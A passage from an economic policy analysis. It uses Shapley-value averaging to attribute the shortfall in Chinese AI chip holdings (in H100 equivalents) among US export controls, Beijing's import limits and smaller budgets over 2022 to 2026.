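| Beijing's limits | 190 | 10 |
| Average | 110 | 90 |

Removing either limit first seems to have little effect because the other still blocks most purchases, so most of the shortfall is attributed to whichever limit is removed second. Both orders account for the full 200, and neither is more correct. Averaging them treats the two governments alike and attributes 110 to the export controls and 90 to Beijing's limits. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among those who produced it.

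For 2022 to 2024, the order of removal makes no difference. Beijing let in nearly every chip that Washington allowed, so removing Beijing's limits would have added almost nothing. The US controls therefore account for the whole shortfall of 0.1 million H100e, or up to 0.4 million in the high case.

For 2025 and 2026 the order matters a great deal. Holdings at the end of 2026 were 3.5 million H100e with both limits in place and would have been 5.2 million with neither. The two figures in between are rougher:

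- Without Beijing's limits but with the US controls, the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong would have entered the mainland, for a total of about 4.1 million.
- Without the US controls but with Beijing's limits, Chinese firms would have bought about 0.6 million H100e more from Nvidia by July 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 million less from Chinese designers. If Beijing had then kept out legal imports and tolerated unofficial ones, as it did in fact, the total would have been about 3.6 million.

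Removing the export controls therefore adds 0.1 million if done before lifting Beijing's limits and 1.1 million if done after, for an average of 0.6 million. Beijing's limits account for the remaining 1.1 million of the shortfall.

This split treats Beijing's policy as independent of the US controls, but Beijing probably imposed its limits on private companies mostly in response to them. If state-backed buyers account for 40% of purchases, 60% of the 1.1 million H100e shortfall attributed to Beijing should be attributed to the US controls instead.

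| Cause | End of 2024 | End of 2026, Beijing's policy independent | End of 2026, limits on private buyers caused by the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Beijing's limits | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Smaller budgets and other causes | 4.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Total shortfall | 4.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

The large figures for budgets also depend on which cause is removed first. They assume that the controls are lifted while Chinese firms keep their own budgets. If Chinese firms had instead had American budgets since 2022 while the controls stayed, they could have bought four times as many H20s before the ban, adding 0.7 million H100e, and paid smugglers for more chips. They could not have bought many more Chinese chips, because Huawei was short of memory. Their holdings at the end of 2025 might have been 1 million H100e higher. Lifting the controls would then have closed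 nearly all of the remaining shortfall of 12.7 million, provided Nvidia could have made the chips. Averaging the two orders attributes about half of the shortfall to the controls and half to budgets.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony for an April 2026 hearing of the US House committee on competition with China, names both compute and capital as the industry's constraints. Comparing the two orders shows how both can be severe even though removing either one alone changes little. Only the first order is relevant to estimating what Chinese firms would have held without the controls, because it removes the rules and leaves Chinese budgets roughly as they were. The second order matters more as those budgets grow. Chinese technology companies are on course to double their capital spending in 2026, and each additional dollar they cannot spend on Nvidia's best chips adds to the effect of the controls.
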